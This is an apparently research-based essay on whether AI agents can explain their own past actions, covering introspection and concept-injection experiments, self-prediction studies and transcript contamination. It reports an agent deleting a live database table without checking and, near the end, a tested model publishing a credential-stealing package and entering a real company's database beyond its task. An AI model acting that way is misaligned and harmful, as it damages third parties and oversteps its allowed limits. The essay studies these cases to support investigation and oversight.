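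*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent working only from the visible conversation cannot make a decision and keep it to itself, as people can. Suppose the agent is hosting a game of Hangman and the word so far is "_ a _ e", which fits both "cake" and "game". The player guesses K. If the agent had secretly chosen "cake", it would have to say yes, and if it had chosen "game", it would have to say no. But the conversation is identical in both cases, so the agent's chance of saying yes is identical too, which means it cannot be keeping to a word it chose earlier.

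Kocakir and Ugurdag saw this happen in November 2026, when they played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode. They asked it to think of a five-digit number and then say, for each guess, how many digits were right. It claimed to have picked a number every time, but its answers eventually contradicted each other in all five games. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685. When the player guessed 73685, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were correct. At the end of each game, they asked ChatGPT for its number. In four games, it named a number that contradicted at least four of its own answers, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten.

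Five games on one account are a small test, and OpenAI does not document whether the voice product keeps hidden reasoning between turns. Still, the games show that a fluent answer proves little. If the investigator asks the agent whether it had settled on customers_old before it saw the list of tables, it will probably answer whether or not it has any basis for doing so.

Kocakir and Ugurdag go further and write that a decision the model never writes down leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware. That is too strong for decisions that the text largely determines. When G. and Lindsey asked Llama to "think of a food", it tended to return to the same food across 50 attempts, and there were signs of the choice in the cache before it wrote anything. This doesn't show that the model has a separate memory, since a fresh instance reading the same request would form the same leaning. But the agent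 could have been leaning towards customers_old before it wrote anything about it, and processing the complete transcript again would restore that leaning, even though no reader could find it in the text.

### Where the argument fails

A stored transcript may omit text the agent had, such as the developer's standing instructions, or include text the agent no longer had. In the simplest systems, according to Pakniyat, a model that reaches its maximum length keeps only the most recent text. If the list of tables had already dropped out when the agent issued its command, a fresh instance with room for the whole transcript would still have the forty connections in its context. It might then explain the deletion by a number the original agent could not see. The argument works only if "complete" means the exact text in the context when the agent acted, which is not always what a company stores.

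Unsaved reasoning is a more serious problem. If the company didn't keep the chain of thought, a fresh instance can write new reasoning for the same command, but the new reasoning may not match what the agent wrote the first time. Some interfaces let developers send earlier reasoning back to the model, which helps only if somebody saved it. A paused run that still has its unsaved reasoning in context has information the file lacks, and closing the session could destroy that information.

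The argument also assumes that the weights stay the same, but companies regularly replace their models. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes storing the original text along with each session's cache, because the cache becomes useless when the model changes. A newer model can read the transcript, but it will form its own internal state from it. G. and Lindsey compared five models from different developers, and each was more certain about the next word when it read its own writing than when it read any of the others'. A model's direct successor may be more similar to it than those five were to each other, but that doesn't mean the successor can explain the earlier model's actions equally well.

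Numerical differences matter much less. Pakniyat's proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real chips round, and they can round slightly differently depending on how a server divides the work. A recomputed state may therefore differ slightly from the original. These differences have little chance to grow while the model reads a transcript, because the words are already fixed. Once it starts to answer, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks, and so change the rest of the answer. It is therefore sensible to ask more than once. *Real Long-Term Memory for AI* (2026) describes a way to avoid recomputing by saving the cache to disk and restoring it byte for byte.

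An investigator may want to question an instance that has seen no records, but saved notes can prevent this. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent describes a file where the agent keeps notes from previous sessions, including mistakes to avoid. The software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the file, whichever comes first, into each new context. If the garden-tool agent had such a file and wrote "removed unused table customers_old" in it, a fresh instance would start with that sentence. Such notes are more like an officer's notebook than a memory. The investigator can read them and should treat them as part of the record.

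A few designs do give a model something closer to separate memory. According to *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, the cache is only working memory unless a system explicitly stores it and uses it again in later sessions. *LiveMem* (2026) considers how a model could keep an internal state after the text behind it has left the context. An agent built that way might retain some effect of the forty connections after the list had left its context. Its current text would not be enough to rebuild that state, but running the whole history through the same system again might be enough. The recomputation argument holds for ordinary models with a complete record, so investigators need to check that the model is ordinary and the record complete.

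### Planting a concept in a model

The recomputation argument concerns where information is located and leaves open whether a model can report it. For example, an agent's activations might show how strongly it associated "old" with "abandoned", which no human could learn from the transcript. If the agent could report that accurately, it would have privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own states that an outside observer with the same visible evidence lacks.

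This is hard to test because researchers usually don't know what a model's internal state contains and so cannot check its report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by adding a known concept to the model's internal state. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey asked a model to talk about the word, recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result is a pattern of numbers that roughly represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

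Claude Opus 4.1, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey injected concepts at the most effective layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the injected concept and reported an injection before mentioning that concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own mention of the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections also did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

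The model did much worse when nobody had told it about injections. Lindsey asked it only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, and 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept. An investigator's open question about an incident is closer to this version of the test.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two very large models whose weights are public. The models were better at noticing an injection than at saying what it was. When one of them, Qwen3-235B, named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, with no apparent connection to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then make up what it is. If the same is true of incidents, an agent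 might be right that something went wrong at a certain step but wrong about what it was.

Training also affects whether a model reports an injection. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied Gemma3-27B, a model from Google. Before its training as an assistant, the model reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there had been one. The finished assistant made no false reports but missed most injections. When the researchers disabled the internal pattern that makes it refuse requests, it detected nearly six times as many, but it also gave some false alarms. A model that says it noticed nothing may therefore have learned in training to deny noticing injections.

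### Words the model did not choose

In another experiment, Lindsey asked a question closer to one an investigator would ask. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the model's answer with a random word such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

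A model could reach that verdict in two ways. It could reread the sentence and judge, as any reader could, that "bread" was an unlikely reply. Or it could use its activations from before the reply, which contain traces of what it had been about to say. To test this, Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activations as it read the sentence, leaving the text unchanged. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word much less often. Injecting an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply. The model was therefore relying at least partly on its earlier activations.

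For the garden-tool company, this ability could help distinguish a deliberate deletion from a mistake in the table's name. The log entry is the same in both cases, but the activations from just before the command might differ.

The experiment also shows how such testimony could go wrong. When the injection led the model to accept "bread" as the word it had intended, the model made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Researchers call this confabulation, an explanation that sounds sincere but does not reflect the behaviour's real cause. An investigator who heard only the explanation could not tell that somebody else had chosen the word.

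### Detecting an injection after it has ended

In Lindsey's main test the injection continued while the model answered, so the model might have been reacting to the injection as it happened rather than recalling it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by injecting a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening exchange, whose words they had fixed in advance. They then switched the injection off and asked the model about it, when the only remaining trace was in the model's cache.

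When the researchers asked a plain question, the injection barely changed the probability that the model would answer yes. When they added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9 percent after an injection and 0.8 percent without one.

| Experiment | Model and conditions | Detection when a concept was injected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
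| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, best layer and strength | About 20%, with the concept named | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B, refusal disabled | 63.8% | 7.3% |
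| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the model's probability of saying yes, whereas the others classified written answers. Where a row shows no false positives, the true rate could still be above zero. None in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and none in 30 trials with up to about 10 percent.

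Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also looked inside the model while it was preparing its answer. After an injection, the signal for "yes" came close to 100 percent in layers near the end of the network, then fell sharply in the last two or three. They could also often work out which of nine concepts they had injected. Under the most favourable prompt, they recovered about half the information needed to name the concept correctly every time. They could almost always recover "programming", but never "cats" or "bread". So the model could carry a trace of an earlier event, including some of its content, and still deny the event when asked.

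The results depended heavily on the wording. Yes-or-no accuracy was highest, at 84 percent (guessing would give 50), when meaningless filler text came before a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient. The document that had helped Qwen lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75 percent to 38. An investigator has no such figures for an incident, so she would not know whether her wording was bringing out a trace or hiding it.

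### From planted concepts to ordinary memories

In some of these cases, the model may have detected only that something was strange. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often called this an injected thought too. The models still failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer.

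Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, showed that models can at least tell where a concept has been injected. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model to name the position. Three small models named the right one in 44 to 66 percent of trials on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The researchers had first selected the concepts that each model located best, which inflates the result. The models also named a position in 11 to 37 percent of trials without an injection.

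An honest mistake is not strange in this way. If the agent took "old" to mean abandoned, that belief fitted the table's name and the task. Its activations may have been ordinary, in which case a mechanism that responds to disturbances would not have responded. The belief that nobody uses a table is also more complicated than a single concept like bread. Lindsey also cautions that injection puts models in a situation they don't encounter in training or use.

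Injection also violates the recomputation argument's assumption that the text and weights determine the activations, as they do in an ordinary run. An injected concept is in the activations but not in the text, so a fresh instance given the transcript would have no trace of it. Detecting an injection shows that a model can read something from its internal state, but not that an ordinary agent's state contains anything a complete transcript would fail to restore. If somebody did alter the activations during an agent's run, however, the original session could hold evidence that the transcript does not.

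G. and Lindsey come closest to testing ordinary internal states. They asked Llama-3.1-70B questions such as "think of a food" and then had it report whether somebody else had written the start of its answer. They replaced the part of the cache that covered the question with the cache from a similar question, such as a request to describe haggis, rather than adding an artificial pattern. When Llama had freely written about another food, the swap could make it claim that somebody else had written its opening, and this worked in all eight topics tested. When the researchers had written an opening about haggis, the swap made Llama accept it as its own. In the five topics tested this way, the probability that Llama would report interference fell from between 56 and 99 percent to below 1 percent in four and to 16 percent in the fifth. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, which suggests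 that Llama compared its intention with its words only when it had to report who wrote the opening.

Llama formed these intentions by reading an ordinary question, so they resemble an agent's state before a deletion more closely than an injected concept does. But the prompts were very simple, and G. and Lindsey did not test agents whose context mixes their own words with long tool outputs. Without the swap, a fresh instance of Llama given the same question and answer would also rebuild the same intention. Withholding the transcript from an agent would therefore remove this kind of evidence along with the record.

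## How accurately AI systems explain their own behaviour

Suppose the investigator asks the garden-tool agent why it deleted customers_old, and it replies that the word "old" made the table look abandoned. Most people would find that plausible, but it is correct only if the name caused the deletion. In that case, the agent would probably have spared the same table under another name, such as customers_live. Even a correct answer might not come from privileged access, because anyone reading the transcript could have guessed it.

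An answer can also reveal something about an AI system's internal state and still be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this point about a tool from Anthropic that turns a model's activations into English. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A description can therefore contain enough information to identify an internal state while misdescribing what the state does. Likewise, the agent might mention the full disk only when a particular internal state was present. An expert could then learn something about the agent from its answer, even if that state had nothing to do with the deletion.

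### What people get wrong about their own reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often misreport the causes of their own judgments. In one of their experiments, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

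Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explaining their own behaviour look for a reason that would normally make sense, as an onlooker would. They also found that outsiders who had only heard an experiment described tended to guess the same reasons that the participants gave. This suggests testing any explanation by comparing it with one from an observer who has the same evidence. If the person does no better than the observer, the explanation may still be right, but it adds nothing the observer couldn't have worked out.

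Their argument was about causes. They accepted that people know much about what they are noticing or thinking that no observer knows. An officer's statement that he saw a gun is therefore more reliable than his explanation of why he fired. Later results have been less bleak, even on causes. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment from the same year in which people said how much weight they gave to different features when choosing between options. Their answers correlated at about 0.80 with the weights their choices implied.

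In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it gives information about an AI system's internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that takes no more computation. In their example, someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly say that he has a fever, but this isn't introspection, because anyone else who looks at the thermometer can say the same.

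### Two tests that found no inside knowledge

Song and colleagues applied their definition to a different kind of temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely words. Comşa and Shanahan had earlier described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged its own temperature from that sentence, which they counted as a modest form of introspection. Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Models judging their own temperature were no more accurate than other models judging it, and none did better than chance.

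This is weaker evidence than it looks. The software applies the temperature after the model has computed how likely each word is, so the setting affects the activations only through the words it helps to pick. A model that can't report its temperature might still be able to report something about its own computation.

A model's knowledge of language is internal to it, and the probabilities it gives to sentences show which ones it treats as normal. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) compared those probabilities with what models said when asked directly. A model's answers were often good, but they matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. There was therefore no sign that the answers drew on information available only to the model itself.

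### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Looking Inward*, using models that are now long outdated. They asked questions such as "If someone gave you this half-finished sentence to complete, what would be the second character of your answer?" They trained Llama 3.1 70B on questions like this about its own behaviour. They then trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same kind of facts about Llama, and tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had seen in training.

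Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 percent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 percent of the time. After the first 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour, giving GPT-4o more barely improved its predictions.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another company's model, which changed how it answered ordinary prompts. They did not train it further to predict its own behaviour. Its predictions still matched its new behaviour (35.4 percent) more often than its old behaviour (21.7 percent), which is hard to explain if it had only memorised facts about how it used to behave.

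Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then reports the second character. That would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, as when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. The garden-tool agent's deletion came after several steps of reasoning and tool use, so it is more like the film review than the single word.

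An investigator can already see from the transcript what an agent did, and wants to know what influenced it. On the question closest to this, the model's advantage over an outsider also disappeared. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether pressure from a user, such as "Are you sure?", would change an answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 percent of the time.

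### Reporting how much each reason counted

Plunkett and colleagues asked models directly what influenced their choices. They gave 100 characters different decisions to make, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and assigned each character random weights for five features. Macbeth might care a lot about high ceilings and slightly dislike natural light. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. Then, in separate contexts, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature.

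| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures are correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights their choices implied. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the reports account for, which rose from roughly a quarter to a little over half. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

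The models couldn't have guessed the random weights by common sense, as the original models' scores confirm, or inferred them from their own choices, which weren't in the context. But the study didn't test a different model trained on the same choices, which might have reported the weights just as well. Plunkett and colleagues also say that training a model to choose in a certain way may have taught it to describe itself that way, without any introspection.

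They then tested preferences that nobody had trained into the models, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. Training on correct reports again raised the correlations, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. Common sense is much harder to rule out as an explanation here, because a model's idea of what Valjean would buy presumably comes from general knowledge, which an outsider could also use to guess it.

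These weights are general tendencies, like the preferences that Atkinson and colleagues taught their model, so they may not have caused this particular deletion.

### What each experiment rules out

Singh and colleagues, whose trials with prompts about an obsession cast doubt on the concept-injection results, also set out two requirements for demonstrating introspection. A model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input. It must also come from a process that represents those states as states, which they call second-order computation. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold. Such a program could be very reliable without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

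Singh and colleagues found that some apparent successes fail even the requirement about the input. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups using a model's own activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, so it appeared to be reading its own activations. For one way of making the labels, Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier did as well or better using only the words, before the model had processed them in context. For another, when they broke the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

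They got a similar result for an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they would hold to a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. For Llama 3 70B, a classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50 and 55 percent on the two versions of the task, compared with 46 and 54 percent for the model itself.

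| Experiment | What it rules out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ji-An and colleagues | Very little | The model infers the labels from the text |
| Binder and colleagues | Learning only from the training examples, since the other model had them too | The model works out its answer internally and reads off the detail |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Common sense about the random weights, and inference from its own choices | Stored self-knowledge, which another model might learn equally well |
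| Song and colleagues, on temperature | A private source for the temperature reports | The models might still have access to other states, ones their activations do contain |

An investigator can be less strict than Singh and colleagues about second-order computation. If an agent could silently rerun its decision and accurately report what determined it, the report would be useful to her even if the agent had not represented its own state as a state. But the report must contain information she couldn't get from the transcript, and only Binder's experiment provides much evidence that such reports can.

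### Using experiments as the answer key

All of these studies avoid asking "why did you do that?", because researchers rarely know the true answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead tests explanations by changing the prompt and running the model again. A correct explanation should predict which changes alter the model's behaviour. For the deletion, researchers could rename the table, run the agent many times, and count how often it still deletes the table.

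They automated the process in four steps:

1. Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, rerun the model each time, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
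4. Have a separate judge check whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference. The names apparently caused the mistake, although the model had often worked through the arithmetic correctly just before giving the wrong range.

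Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The answer was yes if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed the rate by 15 or less. Because the answers come from the reruns, they don't depend on the investigator's theory being right. The edits with a "no" answer are also hard to spot, because the investigator had thought each of them worth trying.

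Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to answer these questions about themselves. Each question came straight after the model's own transcript, as an investigator's would. They trained the first model, Qwen3-8B, on nearly 37,000 questions from investigations by Opus, so it may just have picked up the judgment of a much stronger model. Nobody could use this method on the most capable models, because there is no much stronger model to investigate them. The researchers therefore had a far larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, investigate itself, and trained it on about 40,000 questions from its own experiments.

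Both models improved a lot on investigations they had not trained on, including some from a different source of transcripts. They became about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts but had no special training. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a task that the training had not covered. In it, a user describes a personal dispute, says who they think was in the wrong, and asks the model for its view. The task is to judge whether the model would have answered differently if the user had not given an opinion.

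| | Said yes when the opinion had changed the answer | Said yes when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3-8B's transcripts | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after investigating itself | 11% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3.5-397B's transcripts | 32% | 3% |

Before training, the small model always reported the influence and the large one never did, so their answers didn't show whether the influence was real. After training, the large model still answered no in 89 percent of the cases where the influence was real, but it never reported an influence that wasn't there. A yes from it would therefore be strong evidence of influence, but a no would be almost worthless as evidence against it. On exam questions with a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed answer, the large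 model reported 45 percent of the real influences, up from 19 percent, and still made almost no false reports. The small model did worse on these questions because, although it reported 83 percent of the real influences, it also reported an influence in 53 percent of the other cases.

The training worked less well for open questions, which are what an investigator would normally ask. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models to write out the causes of their behaviour, along with experiments that would confirm them. On the planted opinions and hints, the large model's accuracy in explaining whether the hint had mattered rose from 59 to 68 percent, while the small model's did not improve.

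They also gave the explanations to other models, which had to predict the effects of edits to the prompt. The explanations helped weak models but misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. A specific explanation can at least be tested. If the agent says it would have kept the table if the list had shown when someone last used it, the investigator can add that column and check whether the agent keeps the table.

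### Inside information or practice?

A model that explains itself well after investigating itself might have learned only from its experiments, as an outsider could. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 questions each about themselves, then trained each on as many about the other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. They didn't repeat this check with the large model, so its results after investigating itself are no evidence of privileged access.

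In another of their experiments, Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits no better with three kinds of tool for reading Gemma's activations than with the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but they almost never linked the two as cause and effect. Perhaps the link is in the activations and better tools would find it. For now, even an investigator with access to the model's internals would probably learn more about causes by rerunning the model than by reading its activations.

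Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found the opposite on three narrower tasks. They trained models to describe what an internal feature represents, predict the effect of swapping part of the activations, and predict the effect of removing part of the input. On all three, each model explained itself better than other models explained it, even more capable ones. The third task is close to the one Karvonen and colleagues used, and both teams tested the same pair of small models.

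Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. They suggest a model may first have to learn its own general habits, which an outsider can learn too, before any private information makes a difference. It would reach that point sooner on a narrow task. Or the effect may just be fragile. Li and colleagues also found that models explained each other better the more alike they were. If a company has retired the model behind an incident, a close relative may therefore explain that model's behaviour better than an unrelated model would.

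The newest evidence for privileged access comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026). The researchers gave a model, Qwen3.6-27B, a separate "observer" role that answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as an assistant. They trained the observer on about 50,000 examples. Half were about what the assistant would do next, and half were about replies it had given under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. They then tested whether the observer could detect behaviours such as lying, cheating on programming tasks, and giving in to a user's opinion.

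The scores below measure how well each method separates the cases where the assistant misbehaved from those where it didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Who answers the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| The observer, which is the same model in its new role | 0.907 |
| GLM-5.3, a more capable outside model, with no special training | 0.828 |
| The original assistant, in an ordinary follow-up question | 0.776 |
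| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's examples | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's examples | 0.647 |

The researchers take the gap between the observer and the two outside models trained on its examples as evidence of privileged access. That gap probably exaggerates the effect, because something other than a lack of inside information must also have held the outside models back. They did badly even on a test that required no inside information, which asked whether the assistant had lied about being human or about running code. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on that test just by reading the transcript, but in the runs with separate scores for each test, the two outside models scored only 0.52 to 0.63.

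GLM-5.3 is harder to beat, but it didn't have the observer's training, so that comparison is unfair in the other direction. When both reasoned before answering, they scored almost the same, at 0.823 and 0.822. The researchers leave open whether the observer looks inward or has just learned to model the assistant well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from the same month, calls privileged access a hypothesis and cites results on both sides.

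A side experiment in the same work is more like Binder's and had a similar result. The task was to predict features of the assistant's reply before it was written, such as its opening words or the example it would choose. The observer was right 63 percent of the time, and the original assistant was right 58 percent of the time even without special training, compared with 48 percent for GLM-5.3, the outside model. So far, models seem to have a clearer advantage in predicting what they are about to write than in explaining what they have already written.

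The researchers found a related problem when they asked models about bias. They had the models estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all the world's giraffes. When the user added that a high estimate would send money to a bad cause, the estimates shifted. The models were more likely to predict that such a remark would sway a future answer than to acknowledge that it had swayed one they had just given.

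Training may reduce this kind of reluctance. After the researchers trained the observer, they asked the assistant ordinary follow-up questions again, and its score rose from 0.776 to 0.892. They don't know whether the assistant had become better at describing itself or had started behaving in ways that were easier to describe.

### When holding back the transcript protects something

Suppose the agent deleted the table because training had given it a habit of trusting names, and it has no privileged access to that habit. It then has to base its explanation on whatever it can read and on general knowledge about how agents go wrong. Withholding the transcript would only leave it making the same kind of guess with less evidence. The agent has no separate memory that the transcript could distort, so the investigator may as well let it read everything about the run.

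If the agent has some access to the cause, its answer might include something that no reader of the transcript could supply, such as how close it came to choosing a different table. It is then worth getting the agent's answer before anyone tells it about the failed orders or suggests a theory. But in the experiments whose results support privileged access to a particular response, the model had the text that led to that response in its context. Binder's models had the prompt, and the observer had the whole conversation. Withholding that text would also remove the access, so the investigator should at first withhold only information from after the deletion.

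An AI system doesn't need to see the record of an incident to answer questions about its general tendencies. An investigator can ask a new instance, without showing it the transcript, how it decides which database tables are safe to delete, and its answer can't draw on the incident.

She can also apply the test that Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests, by giving the same transcript to an unrelated model and asking it why the agent deleted the table. If the two explanations match, the agent's may well be right, but she could have got it without asking the agent. If they differ, the agent's explanation might draw on information that the other model lacks, or it might be confabulated. To find out, she would have to change the table's name or the list of connections, rerun the agent from just before the deletion, and see which explanation predicts what it does.

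## How a transcript changes an AI system's explanation

If the investigator asks her question in the garden-tool agent's original session, the agent answers from everything in its context, including what it wrote after the deletion. That later text can change its answer, even though an ordinary language model has no separate memory that the text could alter.

For an AI system, contamination happens when text that entered the context after the event, including the question itself, changes the account so that it no longer shows what the system took to be true when it acted. The investigator can test for this directly by cutting the context back to just before the deletion, asking the agent what it takes customers_old to be, and comparing its answers with those it gives at the end of the run.

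Suppose the agent deleted the table, wrote "removed unused table customers_old", and then worked on other jobs for an hour. Four things could change its explanation:

- Earlier commitments: the agent has already written that the table was unused, and it may repeat or defend that.
- The wording of the question: "What happened to customers_old?" and "Did you check whether anyone was using customers_old?" may get different answers from the same context.
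- The expected audience: the agent may admit more or less depending on who it thinks will read the answer and what that reader already knows.
- Details supplied by the record: if the investigator pastes in the checkout errors, the agent may fit its explanation to them, perhaps by claiming it had worried about the open connections.

What the agent wrote before it acted may have helped cause the action. If the agent wrote that the table looked like a leftover and then deleted the table, that sentence is part of the belief under investigation, so removing it would not make the agent's account more reliable. Only what the agent wrote afterwards can contaminate its account of the deletion.

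### Interrupting a run after the fact

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which versions of its model Claude got into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected. As Anthropic had reported in July, the instructions set no limits on where Claude could look.

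In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 read that an employee of the fictional target regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Mythos 5 registered the name and published a package designed to steal credentials. Fifteen outside systems, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new packages, installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter a real company's database. For almost the whole run, its chain of thought described the internet as a simulation.

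Whether Mythos 5 believed that is the same kind of question as whether an officer mistook a phone for a gun. The record shows that the internet was real, but not what the model thought it was.

Anthropic's researchers removed everything after a chosen point in the transcript, inserted a human message asking a question, and had the model answer. This simulates interrupting the run at that moment, so the model had no information about what it went on to do. The researchers sampled answers at many points in the run and used other models to classify them.

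The results for Mythos 5 come from a single long transcript, so they can't show how often such a pattern occurs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the same model also took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a different test by the UK AI Security Institute.

### Admissions that faded as the run went on

At each point, the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems.

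| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging a possible real-world effect |
|---|---|
| Shortly after it decided to upload the package (about action 70) | Up to about 88% |
| Until about action 170 | Around 60% |
| By action 250 | About 15% |
| From there to the first compaction (about action 870) | Roughly 5% to 25% |
| After the first compaction, including when it published the package (about action 1,400) | Near zero |
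| Just after the second compaction (about action 1,690) | About 40% |
| Remainder of the run | Around 30% |

Admissions were near zero when the model published the package, so the decline can't be because its actions became more innocent. Anthropic suspects that the model's own activity made it more likely to continue with what it had already chosen to do. A separate test of its behaviour supports this. The researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when that message was the last thing in the context, 55 percent when one turn of its own work followed the message, and 40 percent when three turns did.

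Anthropic reports that the two compactions had opposite effects but doesn't explain why. A summary might state as settled fact that the internet is simulated, or it might leave out the long reasoning that had supported that conclusion. An investigator therefore needs to read the summary, because she can't assume that compaction removes earlier commitments.

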